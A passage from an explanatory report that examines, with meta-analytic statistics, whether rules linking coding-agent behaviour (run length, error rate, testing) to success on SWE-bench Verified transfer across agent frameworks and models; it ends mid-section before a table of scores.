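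Prediction intervals are unreliable when there are few studies. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses to measure what share of the true effects the intervals covered. For a good 95% interval, that share should be about 95%. With five studies and high heterogeneity, one method averaged about 95%, but about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. Deeks and colleagues encourage using prediction intervals with about five or more studies. Given the simulation results, an interval from five or ten frameworks seems best treated as a rough guide, because any single one may be far too wide or far too narrow.

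The formula also assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, which may be wrong for agents because loops and pipelines could form two clusters. But Mátrai and colleagues got similar average coverage with skewed or two-peaked distributions, so the small number of studies seems to be the bigger problem.

A prediction interval applies only to new configurations comparable to those used to calculate it. Of Ma and colleagues' 126 configurations, 33 run different models in mini-SWE-agent. An interval calculated from all 126 would describe a new entry from a similar mix, and could be too narrow for a framework nobody has tried. An interval based on one combined effect per framework would be more useful to a developer who wants to know about a new framework. The standard formulas also assume that configurations are independent, but those that share a model, a framework or a set of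 tasks are not.

### Counting signs

The direction split is the easiest of these measures to understand, and it directly measures transfer in sign. Ma and colleagues argue that a roughly balanced split, such as the 47 against 48 they found for error rate, is direct evidence that the same signal plays opposite roles in different configurations. They add that, unlike I², this evidence does not depend on how precise the estimates are.

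Noise alone can produce a nearly even split between positive and negative estimates. If the true effect were exactly zero in 100 configurations, each estimate would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the split would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about 96% of the time. The observed split of 47 to 48 is therefore what we would expect if error rate had no association with success in any configuration. Leaving out estimates near zero does not help, because the remaining ones are still equally likely to be positive or negative.

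Noise can also make frameworks with the same true effect appear to disagree. If the true effect is +0.05 everywhere and the standard error is also 0.05, about 16 in 100 estimates will be negative. In a small configuration with a standard error of 0.31, even a true effect of +0.10 has a 37% chance of coming out negative. When there are few frameworks, estimates that all have the same sign are weak evidence of agreement. If no framework had any real effect, four estimates would all have the same sign one time in eight.

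So a balanced split needs support from the other measures. If all the true effects were zero, Q would be close to k − 1 and I² close to zero. If Q is clearly higher than that, a balanced split does point to real differences around a mean near zero, and τ gives their size. With a τ of 0.02, half of the true effects might be negative, but nearly all would be too small to matter.

Another check is to count only the effects whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Among 100 configurations with no true effect, about two or three should do so in each direction by chance. Fifteen in each direction would be strong evidence of a real reversal.

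Siemens and colleagues suggest estimating the share of comparable settings whose true effect is beyond a threshold that matters in practice. The estimate uses the same distribution as the prediction interval. In the invented example, the estimated share of frameworks with a negative effect is about 4% for run length and 50% for error rate. If a developer cares only about effects stronger than 0.1, then for error rate an estimated 26% of frameworks lie above +0.1, 26% lie below −0.1, and the remaining half or so have no effect worth acting on. These shares are rough because τ is uncertain with only four frameworks.

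## Do rules found in one framework hold in others?

In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma and colleagues applied these statistics to 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified, from 126 configurations in 43 frameworks. They took rules from earlier studies, such as "successful runs are shorter" and "successful runs test their edits", and checked whether each behaviour went with success in each configuration. Rules about run length almost always kept their direction. Rules about errors and testing often did not, although most of those effects were weak.

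### The runs

Ma and colleagues used runs that developers had already published, because running every model in all 43 frameworks would have cost a great deal. The runs come from SWE-bench's repository of leaderboard entries and from Docent, a platform that hosts agent transcripts. About a quarter of them (16,522) are from 33 models in mini-SWE-agent, and the remaining 47,858 are from 93 configurations in 42 other frameworks.

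To be included, a submission had to use SWE-bench Verified, provide logs showing at least one action with the environment's response, and have files identifying the model, the framework and its version, and the outcome of each run. These conditions exclude developers who publish only their final patches. Developers also tend to submit their best set-ups, so the sample probably contains few bad matches between model and framework.

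The 45 parsers sort each action into exploration, modification, testing, navigation, utility commands or "unknown". A fault in one framework's parser would look like a difference in behaviour, so the sorting needs to be reliable. On 500 turns that people labelled by hand, agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Those turns came from only five frameworks, but Ma and colleagues also compared the parsers' output with the raw logs for a 1% sample across all 126 configurations.

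### Behaviour with the model held fixed

Three models appeared in enough frameworks to show how behaviour changes when only the framework does: Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in eight each, and GPT-4o in six. For each model, Ma and colleagues ranked all the runs on a metric, such as the share of actions spent on tests. They then calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ranks associated with the framework. A value of 0 means that knowing the framework doesn't help predict a run's rank, and a value of 0.14 is commonly considered a large effect.

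The effect of the framework (η²) ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across the 27 combinations of model and metric. The median was 0.78 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between tasks don't explain the effect. When Ma and colleagues compared the same model on the same tasks in two frameworks, between 84.5% and 95.5% of the comparisons showed a significant difference (p < 0.001), depending on the model.

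The values of these metrics therefore do not generally transfer between frameworks. If a paper reports that a model spends a fifth of its actions on tests, that figure describes the model in the framework studied, not necessarily in others. Some of the variation, especially in navigation, may come from differences in how frameworks record actions rather than in how the model behaves.

The rules that Ma and colleagues went on to test are associations, which can transfer even where levels do not.

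### Where the rules came from

Ma and colleagues turned earlier findings into seven patterns that a run either shows or does not. The rule about short runs comes from *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025), which compared OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer on average than successful ones in all six pairings of agent and benchmark. The gap ranged from 12.6% for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite to 82.5% for OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified.

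Three patterns are based on *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025): moderate exploration (30% to 50% of actions), quick recovery from the first series of errors, and little variety in the actions near the end of a run. Bouzenia and Pradel studied 40 runs from each of three repair agents, OpenHands, RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover, but only about ten runs per agent had succeeded. Failed runs tended to repeat the same kind of action, such as writing one fix after another without testing any. The third pattern was never a clear prediction because, as Ma and colleagues point out, low variety could mean that the agent is closing in on a solution or that it is stuck.

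The pattern of short error series comes from *Beyond Final Code* by Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025), who also helped write the later study. They examined 3,977 runs by eight agents and found that runs with many Python errors succeeded less often. "Explore before the first edit" comes from a debugging textbook's advice to human programmers.

The testing rule comes from SHEPHERD, which studied 18 models in OpenHands and described agents that wrongly assume they have finished. An earlier OpenHands study with the same first author, *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), described a similar problem called "premature disengagement", in which a model ends the task without checking its solution because it predicts that the solution works. Another model scored runs for this and two related habits, and runs with higher scores solved fewer issues.

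Ma and colleagues reduced SHEPHERD's finding to "at least one test follows an edit", which is much cruder than the original. An agent that tests its first edit and then submits three more without testing them fits this pattern, even though it does what SHEPHERD warns about. The original finding might therefore transfer between frameworks even if the pattern doesn't.

A cut-off taken from one framework can also make a rule impossible to test in another. A run counts as short if it is shorter than the median run in mini-SWE-agent. If every run in another framework is below that median, they all count as short, and the link between short runs and success cannot be calculated.

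Ma and colleagues therefore also tested 13 metrics that need no cut-off. Seven are fairly simple: the number of turns, the shares of exploration, modification and testing, the error rate, the share of errors soon followed by another, and the share of repeated actions. The other six describe the order of actions. To calculate these, they label each turn with its type of action, whether the previous turn produced an error, and whether it falls in the first, middle or last third of the run. They then look at pairs of consecutive turns. The revisit rate is the share of pairs that have already occurred in the run. Without the error and stage labels, the sequence explore, edit, test, edit, test contains four pairs. Only the last, edit-test, has occurred before, so the revisit rate is 25%.

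### Which rules kept their direction

Seven configurations had too few successes or failures to give a reliable effect, leaving 119 configurations for each of the 13 metrics. The table shows five of the 20 results. A positive effect means the behaviour in the first column is associated with success. The direction split lists positive effects first.

| Behaviour | Configurations | Mean effect | Direction split | I² |
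|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer turns | 119 | +0.320 | 111/4 | 91.4% |
| Lower revisit rate | 119 | +0.263 | 113/3 | 90.3% |
| Lower error rate | 119 | +0.006 | 47/48 | 69.4% |
| Smaller share of tests | 119 | −0.036 | 29/55 | 75.7% |
| A test after an edit | 86 | +0.017 | 50/33 | 75.0% |

Ma and colleagues sort behavioural signals into two classes. For "direction-stable" signals, at least 88% of the configurations with a measurable direction show the same direction. A developer can apply the general principle in another framework but has to work out any numerical threshold again. "Direction-unstable" signals, which include error rate and both testing measures, give developers no transferable rule.

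The stable class has six members: number of turns, a yes-or-no version of that measure, revisit rate, backtracking, and two measures of how varied the sequence of actions is. A long run has more opportunities to repeat itself and to try different sequences, so the six largely measure the same thing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and call it "trajectory complexity". Their finding is closer to one stable rule than to six. They also single out backtracking as the most consistent warning sign, but in their own counts revisit rate (113/3) and number of turns (111/4) are more consistent than backtracking (102/8).

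The boundary of the unstable class is less clear. The class includes the self-loop rate (how often an agent stays in the same kind of step), on which configurations split 95/18. Moderate exploration (60/34) and exploring before the first edit (26/12) are in neither class, even though configurations disagree much more on them, so the split is a better guide than the class label.

### Why short runs go with success

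Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same direction in all 19 agents they studied, with effects from 0.17 to 0.57 on an equivalent scale. Both studies used public SWE-bench submissions, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that the result survives a different set of parsers. (The direction reverses when they compare runs on the same task, a problem for the next section.)

The rule may transfer so well because most frameworks have similar stopping rules. An agent usually runs until it either judges that it has succeeded or reaches a limit. RepairAgent has a 40-turn limit, and in Bouzenia and Pradel's sample its failed runs averaged 40 turns and its successful ones 22. AutoCodeRover stops once it has applied a patch, without testing it, and its successful and failed runs had similar average lengths. Rombaut points out that a link between short runs and success can't show whether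 a framework searches efficiently, stops early or has a low limit.

Thresholds transfer badly between frameworks, even when the direction of a finding holds. Counting each thought, action and result as a separate step, Majgaonkar and colleagues found that OpenHands' failed runs on SWE-bench Verified averaged 99 steps, while SWE-agent's successful runs averaged 152. A developer who stopped runs at 99 steps would probably cut off most of SWE-agent's successful ones. The two agents used different models, so the framework may not fully explain the difference, but the threshold would be wrong whatever the cause.

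### How large are the reversals?

For error rate, the differences between configurations are real, but they could be small. The I² of 69.4% implies a Q of about 386, when chance alone would give about 118. This rules out the possibility that error rate was uninformative in every configuration and the even split arose by chance.

Ma and colleagues do not report τ or prediction intervals, but their figures allow a rough calculation. A typical configuration has about 240 solved and 260 unsolved runs, so the standard error of r is about 0.052.

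Rearranging I² = τ²/(τ² + s²) gives τ = s√(I²/(1 − I²)). For error rate, τ is 0.052 × √(0.694/0.306), or about 0.08. For number of turns, τ is about 0.17. The next table applies the same method to all five behaviours, with a standard error of 0.045 for the yes-or-no pattern. These figures are this report's approximations, not results from the study. The method assumes that the estimates for every configuration are equally precise and that the true effects follow a normal distribution.

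| Behaviour | τ | 95% prediction interval | True effect above +0.1 | True effect below −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer turns | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.66 | 90% | 1% |
| Lower revisit rate | 0.16 | −0.05 to 0.58 | 85% | 1% |
| Lower error rate | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.16 | 11% | 9% |
| Smaller share of tests | 0.09 | −0.22 to 0.15 | 7% | 24% |
| A test after an edit | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.17 | 14% | 7% |

An effect of 0.1 is weak. If someone picked one successful and one failed run at random, the successful run would have the lower error rate about 55% of the time. By this estimate, the effect of error rate is between -0.1 and 0.1 in about 80% of configurations. For most developers, then, a run's error rate is close to useless for predicting whether it succeeds, whichever direction the effect has in their framework.

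Some reversals look genuine. With these values of τ and the standard error, about 18 of the 119 configurations should have a significantly positive effect for error rate and about 15 a significantly negative one, compared with about three of each by chance alone.

The testing rules also look better in these estimates than "direction-unstable" sounds. More testing is associated with success in 55 configurations and with failure in 29. In an estimated 24% of configurations, the association with success is strong enough to matter, compared with 7% for failure. A developer with no data from their own framework would therefore still have some reason to expect runs with more tests to do better. But the average effect of a test after an edit is tiny, equivalent to a difference of about two percentage points in success rate when half of the runs include such a test.

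That average also leaves out 33 of the 119 otherwise usable configurations, because V is undefined for frameworks where testing habits are most uniform. If a framework forces every run to test and succeeds more often because of it, this analysis cannot detect the benefit; only a comparison between configurations could. Mehtiyev and Assunção made such a comparison across 19 agents and found that those that spent more of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.50). But one agent solved 78% of tasks with almost no validation, and better models may both test more and solve more.

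Ma and colleagues are wrong to treat the sign counts as independent of precision. Under the approximation, roughly one in eight of the 95 signs counted for error rate is probably wrong, even with the estimates nearest zero left out. The count for number of turns also depends on precision. With 500 runs per configuration, the approximation predicts about four negative estimates among 119, which is the number in the study. With 50 runs per configuration and the same true effects, it predicts about ten.

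The normal approximation is poor at the extremes. In one configuration, the effect of the short-run pattern was −0.36, so long runs were clearly more successful. A normal distribution with these values would almost never produce that result. The configuration may be small, which would make the estimate noisy, or its framework may work in an unusual way. In either case, a prediction interval does not replace checking a rule in the framework where it will be used.

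### Repair or collapse?

According to Ma and colleagues, errors are linked to success in some frameworks and failure in others because frameworks organise the work of finding, changing and checking code differently. In a framework built around quick edits and tests, errors are ordinary feedback, and a run with many of them may show that the agent kept repairing its patch until it worked. In a framework that encourages long exploration, a similar series of errors may mean that the agent is lost and the run is failing.

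This is plausible because they count both failed tests and tracebacks, the messages Python prints when a program crashes, as errors. An agent that reproduces a bug before fixing it will cause one of these on purpose. If a framework's instructions include writing a script to reproduce the bug, a run with no errors may mean that the agent never triggered it. In a framework without that instruction, a larger share of the errors will be mistakes.

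The earlier data from Chen, Ma and Jiang already suggested that the relationship between Python errors and success can reverse from one agent to another. Overall, runs with at least one Python error succeeded about as often as runs with none (54.6% and 54.4%). But runs with errors did worse in five of the eight agents and better in the other three. Blackbox AI succeeded in 61% of runs with errors and 73% of runs without, while ByteDance's MarsCode succeeded in 56% of runs with errors and 46% of runs without. Both gaps are more than twice their standard errors.

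The number of errors may also matter more than the framework's style of work. In the same data, the success rate was 54.4% for runs with no errors, 58.6% with one or two, 54.9% with three to five and 37.2% with 11 to 15. If this curve held in every framework, runs with more errors would succeed more often in a framework where runs have at most two errors, and less often in one where runs usually have between three and 15. The correlation would reverse even though an error meant the same thing in both frameworks. These rates pool eight agents and tasks of varying difficulty, so the curve within any single agent could look different. Researchers could test this explanation by plotting success against the number of errors for each configuration.

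Some of Ma and colleagues' other results fit the idea of repair and collapse. Errors in quick succession are a more consistent warning than errors in general. Having a smaller share of errors soon followed by another is associated with success in 76 configurations and with failure in 13. Having no short series of errors at all is associated with success in 86 and with failure in 13. These effects are weak, averaging about 0.05, but they rarely change direction. Watching for series of errors would therefore work better as a warning across several frameworks than counting all errors.

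Other results fit this explanation less well. If successful repair were the deciding factor, agents that quickly recovered from their first series of errors should do better, but the split is 44/54 and the average effect is practically zero. The paper also doesn't report error-rate effects separately for quick edit-and-test frameworks and exploratory ones, and the explanation depends on that comparison. When Ma and colleagues tested whether framework identity accounts for the differences in error rate, the result was no better than chance, as the next section explains.

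In one intervention on 14 tasks in SWE-agent, the agent had to search for the faulty code again after an error. It solved three tasks instead of two, which is too small a difference to support either explanation.

An agent's behaviour after an error may be more informative than the error itself. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found that agents typically carry on after a decisive error even when they can no longer succeed. Collapse would look like this in a log, and at first it could easily be mistaken for persistent repair. The study recommends that agents confirm their diagnosis before they continue fixing a problem, and that they limit how much effort they spend on recovery.

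### Beyond Python bug fixes

All 126 configurations attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so the results cover bug fixes and similar changes in 12 Python projects. A rule that holds in 43 frameworks on these tasks could still fail in another language, or when an agent writes a new feature and has no bug to reproduce.

The testing results have another weakness. Ma and colleagues say that agents could see the tests in full in every run, and warn that agents may test less when they can already see whether their code passes. That description is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's usual procedure, which hides the grading tests from the agent. If it is accurate, testing may help more in ordinary use than these runs suggest.

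A little evidence comes from other kinds of task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared a simple loop with two frameworks that were more structured, using GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. It measured how often a run with at least one tool error still ended in a correct answer. On the harder of two levels of question, the simple loop made the most tool calls, ran longest and recovered from errors least often. This pattern disappeared on the easier level, but the averages there were noisy because four of the 15 pairings of model and framework had no errors. The measure leaves out error-free runs, so it can show that the success rate after an error depends on the framework, but not that the link between errors and success changes direction.

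## Is the framework responsible for the disagreement?

Where Ma and colleagues can trace the disagreement between configurations to a cause, they conclude that it is mainly the framework, not the model. Their evidence is good for run length but much weaker for errors and tests, whose links with success are the ones that change direction.

### Meta-regression

A moderator is a property of configurations that may explain why their effects differ, such as the framework or the model's family (GPT, Claude and so on). To test one, meta-regression first fits a single mean to all the configurations and estimates τ²(null), the variance of the true effects around that mean. It then fits a separate mean for each framework and estimates τ²(residual), the variance that remains. The moderator accounts for this share of the variance:

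R² = 1 − τ²(residual)/τ²(null)

The earlier invented effects for run length were +0.20, +0.30, +0.40 and +0.50, each with a standard error of 0.05. Suppose the first two come from two models in framework A and the last two from two models in framework B. τ² is still 0.0142 around the common mean of 0.35, but only 0.0025 around the framework means of 0.25 and 0.45. R² is therefore 1 − 0.0025/0.0142, or 82%.

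An R² of 82% is weak evidence here because there are only three ways to split four configurations into two pairs. One of them gives 82% and the other two give zero, so random labels would do as well as the real ones a third of the time. A permutation check applies this reasoning to larger data sets. It shuffles the framework labels among the configurations many times, recalculates R² each time, and counts how often the result is at least as high as the real one.

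### 43 labels against six

Ma and colleagues fitted the framework and the model family separately. For the number of turns, the framework accounted for 64.3% of the variance in effects and the model family for 10.0%. The framework accounted for more of the variance than the model family did for all 13 metrics.

This comparison favours the framework, because Ma and colleagues sorted configurations into 43 frameworks but only six model families, and a moderator with more labels fits more noise. Apart from mini-SWE-agent, the frameworks have only about two configurations each. If a framework has only one configuration, its fitted mean equals that configuration's effect and leaves none of the variance in that framework unexplained, even if the effect is mostly noise. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the framework labels 2,000 times, the shuffled labels still accounted for 33% of the variance on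 average and 45% at the 95th percentile.

Seven of the 13 metrics exceed that threshold. Number of turns does so easily. Its R² has a 95% interval of 52% to 81% and stays above 50% whichever framework is left out. The other six pass narrowly, with R² between 44% and 51%. They are the share of errors soon followed by another and five measures of the order of actions, such as the revisit rate. Two of the six are just under 45%, so the threshold presumably differs a little from metric to metric. For the remaining six of the 13 metrics, including error rate and the share of tests, the real framework labels explained no more of the variation than shuffled labels plausibly could.

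For four signals, model family exceeds its own chance threshold while framework does not: the share of tests, a test after an edit, quick recovery from the first series of errors, and how much of the run takes place just after an error. All four are in the direction-unstable class. This counts against the idea that the framework determines whether errors signal repair or collapse, since the evidence on behaviour after errors suggests that the model does.

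A rough correction makes the two moderators easier to compare. If random labels account for a share c of the variance on average, the corrected value is (R² − c)/(1 − c). Shuffling gave a c of 0.33 for frameworks, but c for families has to be estimated. In an ordinary regression, random labels account on average for (labels − 1)/(configurations − 1) of the variance. With 43 frameworks and 119 configurations, this formula gives 36%, close to the 33% from shuffling. For six families it gives 4%. However, Ma and colleagues also count 792 possible pairings of 44 frameworks with model families, which implies 18 families and a chance share of 14%. The table shows both versions. The corrected figures are approximations, not results from the study.

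| Behaviour | Framework, raw | Family, raw | Framework, corrected | Family, corrected (6 / 18 families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 64% | 10% | 47% | 6% / 0% |
| Revisit rate | 51% | 20% | 27% | 17% / 7% |
| Errors soon followed by another | 44% | 21% | 17% | 18% / 8% |
| Error rate | 36% | 26% | 4% | 23% / 13% |
| Share of tests | 34% | 32% | 2% | 29% / 21% |

After the correction, the framework still has a higher figure than the model family for number of turns, but the family now has the higher figure for error rate and tests. However, the family's figure for error rate did not exceed its own chance threshold, so neither moderator explains why configurations disagree on error rate.

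### What is in a framework label?

A permutation check can show that framework labels contain information about the effects, but not that the framework produced the differences. In the example with four configurations, suppose that framework A's two models are both from the GPT family and framework B's are both from the Claude family. Model family then also has an R² of 82%, and there is no way to tell from the four numbers whether the framework or the model family produced the differences.

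In the real data, only 74 of the 792 possible pairings of framework and model family (9.3%) occur, and 36 of the 44 frameworks have models from just one family. For those 36, the framework label also identifies the family, so some of the variance credited to the framework may be due to the model. Fitting both moderators together would not help much, because there are too few configurations to estimate an effect for each label, and a framework with one family allows no comparison between families. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading the result alongside comparisons that hold the model or the framework fixed.

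In those comparisons, they grouped configurations with similar trajectories and asked whether the framework or the model made more difference to the agents' behaviour. The framework did in 44 of 63 cases, but among agents with long, exploratory runs it was usually the model (12 of 18 cases). These comparisons measure how much an agent does something, such as testing or exploring. They confirm that frameworks change behaviour, but they don't show what changes the link between behaviour and success. The comparison of models in mini-SWE-agent isn't perfectly controlled either, because the framework went from version 0.0.0 to 1.17.2 while the submissions came in. To limit this problem, Ma and colleagues use nine models in version 1.0.0 as their main baseline.

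Even if a study showed that the framework caused a difference in behaviour, the finding would be hard to act on, because a framework combines instructions, tools, budgets and ways of handling context. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same models in SWE-agent, which has about 350 characters of instructions, and OpenHands, which has 5,602. Agents in SWE-agent wrote more scripts to reproduce bugs, while those in OpenHands searched more, but both did about the same amount of validation (18.2 and 20.0 actions per run). The difference in tactics plausibly comes from the instructions, since SWE-agent's include a step for writing such a script, but the two frameworks also have different editing tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

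Researchers can separate the effects of an agent's parts by changing one at a time. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied how the framework manages context while keeping the model the same. With a context window of 128,000 tokens, this hardly changed the stage at which failed runs went wrong. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Over half of Nemotron-3 30B's failures came from not finding the right file, whereas when the much larger Nemotron-3 550B failed, it had usually found the right lines but written a faulty patch. This fits Lewis's experiment, where context handling made a large difference in a small window and none in a large one.

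Properties of frameworks would also make better moderators than their names. A new framework's name won't appear in an existing regression, but its developer can say how it shortens a long history or what it does after an error. Rombaut suggests, for example, that the high cost of failed runs is related to how a framework recovers from errors. A regression on a handful of properties would also fit less noise than one on 43 names. Ma and colleagues propose using properties in future work.

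### Longer or shorter?

A more basic problem is that each effect compares a configuration's solved runs with its failed runs, which are nearly always on different tasks. Short runs may therefore be associated with success simply because hard tasks take longer and fail more often.

Mehtiyev and Assunção could examine this because their 19 agents all attempted the same 500 tasks, giving 9,374 runs. Within each agent, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than solved ones. They then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. In this comparison, solved runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%).

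Both results can be true at once, as an invented example with two agents shows.

| Task | Careful agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| A (easiest) | 20 steps, solved | 10 steps, solved |
| B | 30 steps, solved | 20 steps, failed |
| C | 40 steps, solved | 30 steps, failed |
| D (hardest) | 50 steps, failed | 40 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its solved ones. The careful agent's solved runs average 30 steps and its failed run took 50, while the quick agent averages 10 steps when it solves a task and 30 when it fails. But on tasks B and C, where one agent succeeds and the other fails, the solved run is 10 steps longer than the failed one. Neither pattern indicates whether a particular run is going well, because both agents take 10 more steps for each increase in difficulty, and the careful agent always takes 10 more than the quick one on the same task.

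The comparison within agents does not control for task difficulty, which very probably accounts for some of the gap, since all 19 agents in the real data took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. In the comparison within tasks, differences between agents are uncontrolled. Better models may check their work more thoroughly, and the eight frameworks may count steps differently. The reversal therefore does not show that longer runs help.

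The most stable rule in Ma and colleagues' study, that shorter runs go with success, could hold across frameworks largely because of the benchmark. All the configurations attempted tasks from the same 500, and a task that is hard for one agent is often hard for others. A long run would still be a useful warning sign. But to decide whether to stop it and start again, we need to know whether another attempt at the same task would go better, and the rule was never tested on that.

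If the rule does depend on the tasks, it may fail on other kinds of work. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It examined 1,000 runs on tasks from four benchmarks for tool-using agents. Failed runs were longer in three of the benchmarks but not in BFCL, a test of function calling. The study suggests that agents tend to keep exploring when they fail in more open-ended environments.

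Task difficulty could also produce the reversals for error rate, as Ma and colleagues point out. Suppose that every agent has an error rate of 10% on easy tasks, 30% on medium ones and 15% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A strong agent that fails only the hard tasks has a higher error rate in its successes (20% on average) than in its failures (15%). A weak agent that solves only the easy tasks has a lower error rate in its successes (10%) than in its failures (22.5% on average). The association changes sign even though both agents have the same error rate at each difficulty level. This kind of reversal would depend on how strong the agent is, which may be one reason the model family explains several of the unstable signals better than the framework does. Adding each configuration's success rate as a moderator would be a simple test.

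### Running the same task again

Repeated runs of one configuration on one task would separate these explanations. If some runs succeed and others fail, the difference can't be due to the model, the framework or the difficulty of the task, because all three are the same in every run.

Such mixed results are common. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found them in 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical tasks, where each of 22 models attempted every task three times. The share was 28.0% in *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific code, and 32.6% in *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday delegated tasks. In *MultiVerse*, rerunning a task changed the outcome in about 22% of pairs of runs, and switching to another framework raised this only to about 25%.

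Lee used the mixed pairings to study which tools agents choose. Successful runs stayed slightly closer than failed runs to the set of tools that other models typically used when they succeeded. The gap was 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.053 after adjusting for run length. It became statistically detectable only three quarters of the way through a run. This link between behaviour and outcome is small, but task difficulty can't explain it.

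The largest study of this kind is *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). It measures how well a predictor separates failed from successful runs using the AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The rank-biserial correlation is the same measure on another scale, so the average r of 0.32 for number of turns corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66.

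Published predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94, but they usually pool runs from many tasks. The pooled score is a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = w × AUROC(within) + (1 − w) × AUROC(between)

Here w is the share of comparisons in which both runs come from the same model on the same task. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.07%. In their example, an agent solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. On these runs, a predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but exactly 0.5 within each task. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same confusion in research on reasoning models and notes that w is zero when there is only one attempt per problem. Leaderboard submissions normally contain one run per task, so the effects calculated from them provide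 almost no information about how good and bad attempts at the same task differ.

Once Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held the model and task fixed, most early warning signs nearly disappeared. A predictor based on length scored 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks. They take this as evidence that length has essentially no value once the task is fixed, but they tested only the length so far, after one, three, five and ten turns. At each of those points, every run has the same number of turns, so only the amount of text could differ. The rule about short runs concerns final length, which this predictor did not use. On complete runs from the same collection, a combination of behavioural features scored 0.656, so complete runs contain some predictive information, and final length may be part of it.

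Their data also include a comparison that the meta-regression lacks, between 17 models run in the same framework, OpenClaw. The AUROC within tasks was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.490 and 0.444 for the two strongest, and across all 17 it tended to fall as the models got better. The values for individual models are noisy because there were only 1,000 comparisons in total. Still, this is evidence that the link between behaviour and success can depend on the model even when the framework does not change.

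Stopping long runs didn't help either. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded OpenHands runs under a fixed token budget, using a policy that put the most promising tasks first. When they added a limit on turns, the policy solved fewer tasks.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of final length. They used OpenHands to run each of eight models four times on every SWE-bench Verified task, then ranked each set of four runs by token cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. If shorter runs were better attempts, the cheapest should have been the most accurate. The most expensive runs viewed and edited the same files far more often than the mid-priced ones but were about as accurate, which also casts some doubt on the revisit rate as a warning sign. However, token cost doesn't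 directly measure the number of turns, since one turn can add a few words or a whole file.

Data for a direct test already exist. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs, in which three models attempted each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times in each of two frameworks at each of two randomness settings. Researchers could compare the number of turns in solved and failed runs of the same model, framework and task. If failed runs were still longer in both frameworks, the rule about short runs would be a finding about agent behaviour, and it would have transferred between frameworks. If the gap disappeared, the rule would mostly reflect which tasks are hard.

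## Do scores and model rankings survive a change of framework?

Most people who choose a model go by its success rate, not by how it behaves. That rate often changes by ten points or more when the same model runs in another framework, so scores transfer badly. It is harder to judge whether rankings transfer. Some careful studies conclude that the framework matters far more than the model, and others conclude the reverse, mainly because the studies compared different kinds of models and frameworks.

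### Four scores from one benchmark

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a command line, from compiling software to breaking ciphers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists the official scores of two models in two frameworks:

| | Terminus-Kira | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% | 68.5% |

Opus and Gemini both score 74.7 in Terminus-Kira, but Gemini leads by 5.6 points in Terminus-2. A variance decomposition splits each score into the overall average, here 70.2, and three deviations, one each for the model, the framework and their pairing. Opus is 1.4 points below the average and Gemini 1.4 above, while Terminus-Kira is 4.5 above and Terminus-2 4.5 below. Adding the model and framework deviations to the average predicts 70.2 − 1.4 + 4.5 = 73.3 for Opus in Terminus-Kira. The actual score is 1.4 points higher,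 and this difference is the interaction between model and framework. Squaring the deviations and dividing each by their total shows that the framework accounts for 84% of the variance, the model for 8% and the interaction for 8%.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied a similar decomposition to 143 runs from the same benchmark's leaderboard and got almost the opposite result, attributing 88% of the variance to the model, 8% to the framework and 4% to the pairing. Both results can be right, because the shares depend on which models and frameworks are compared. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about equally strong, so there is hardly any variance between them, while the leaderboard's 55 models vary widely in strength.

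### Close models in distant frameworks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long tasks, scores often vary at least as much between frameworks as between comparable models.

To test this, they ran three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three frameworks of their own. The minimal framework sends the model its whole history and never retries a failed tool. The improved one compresses the history, offers fewer tools and retries after some failures. The full one also checks the agent's work at each step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The scores are averages of two runs:

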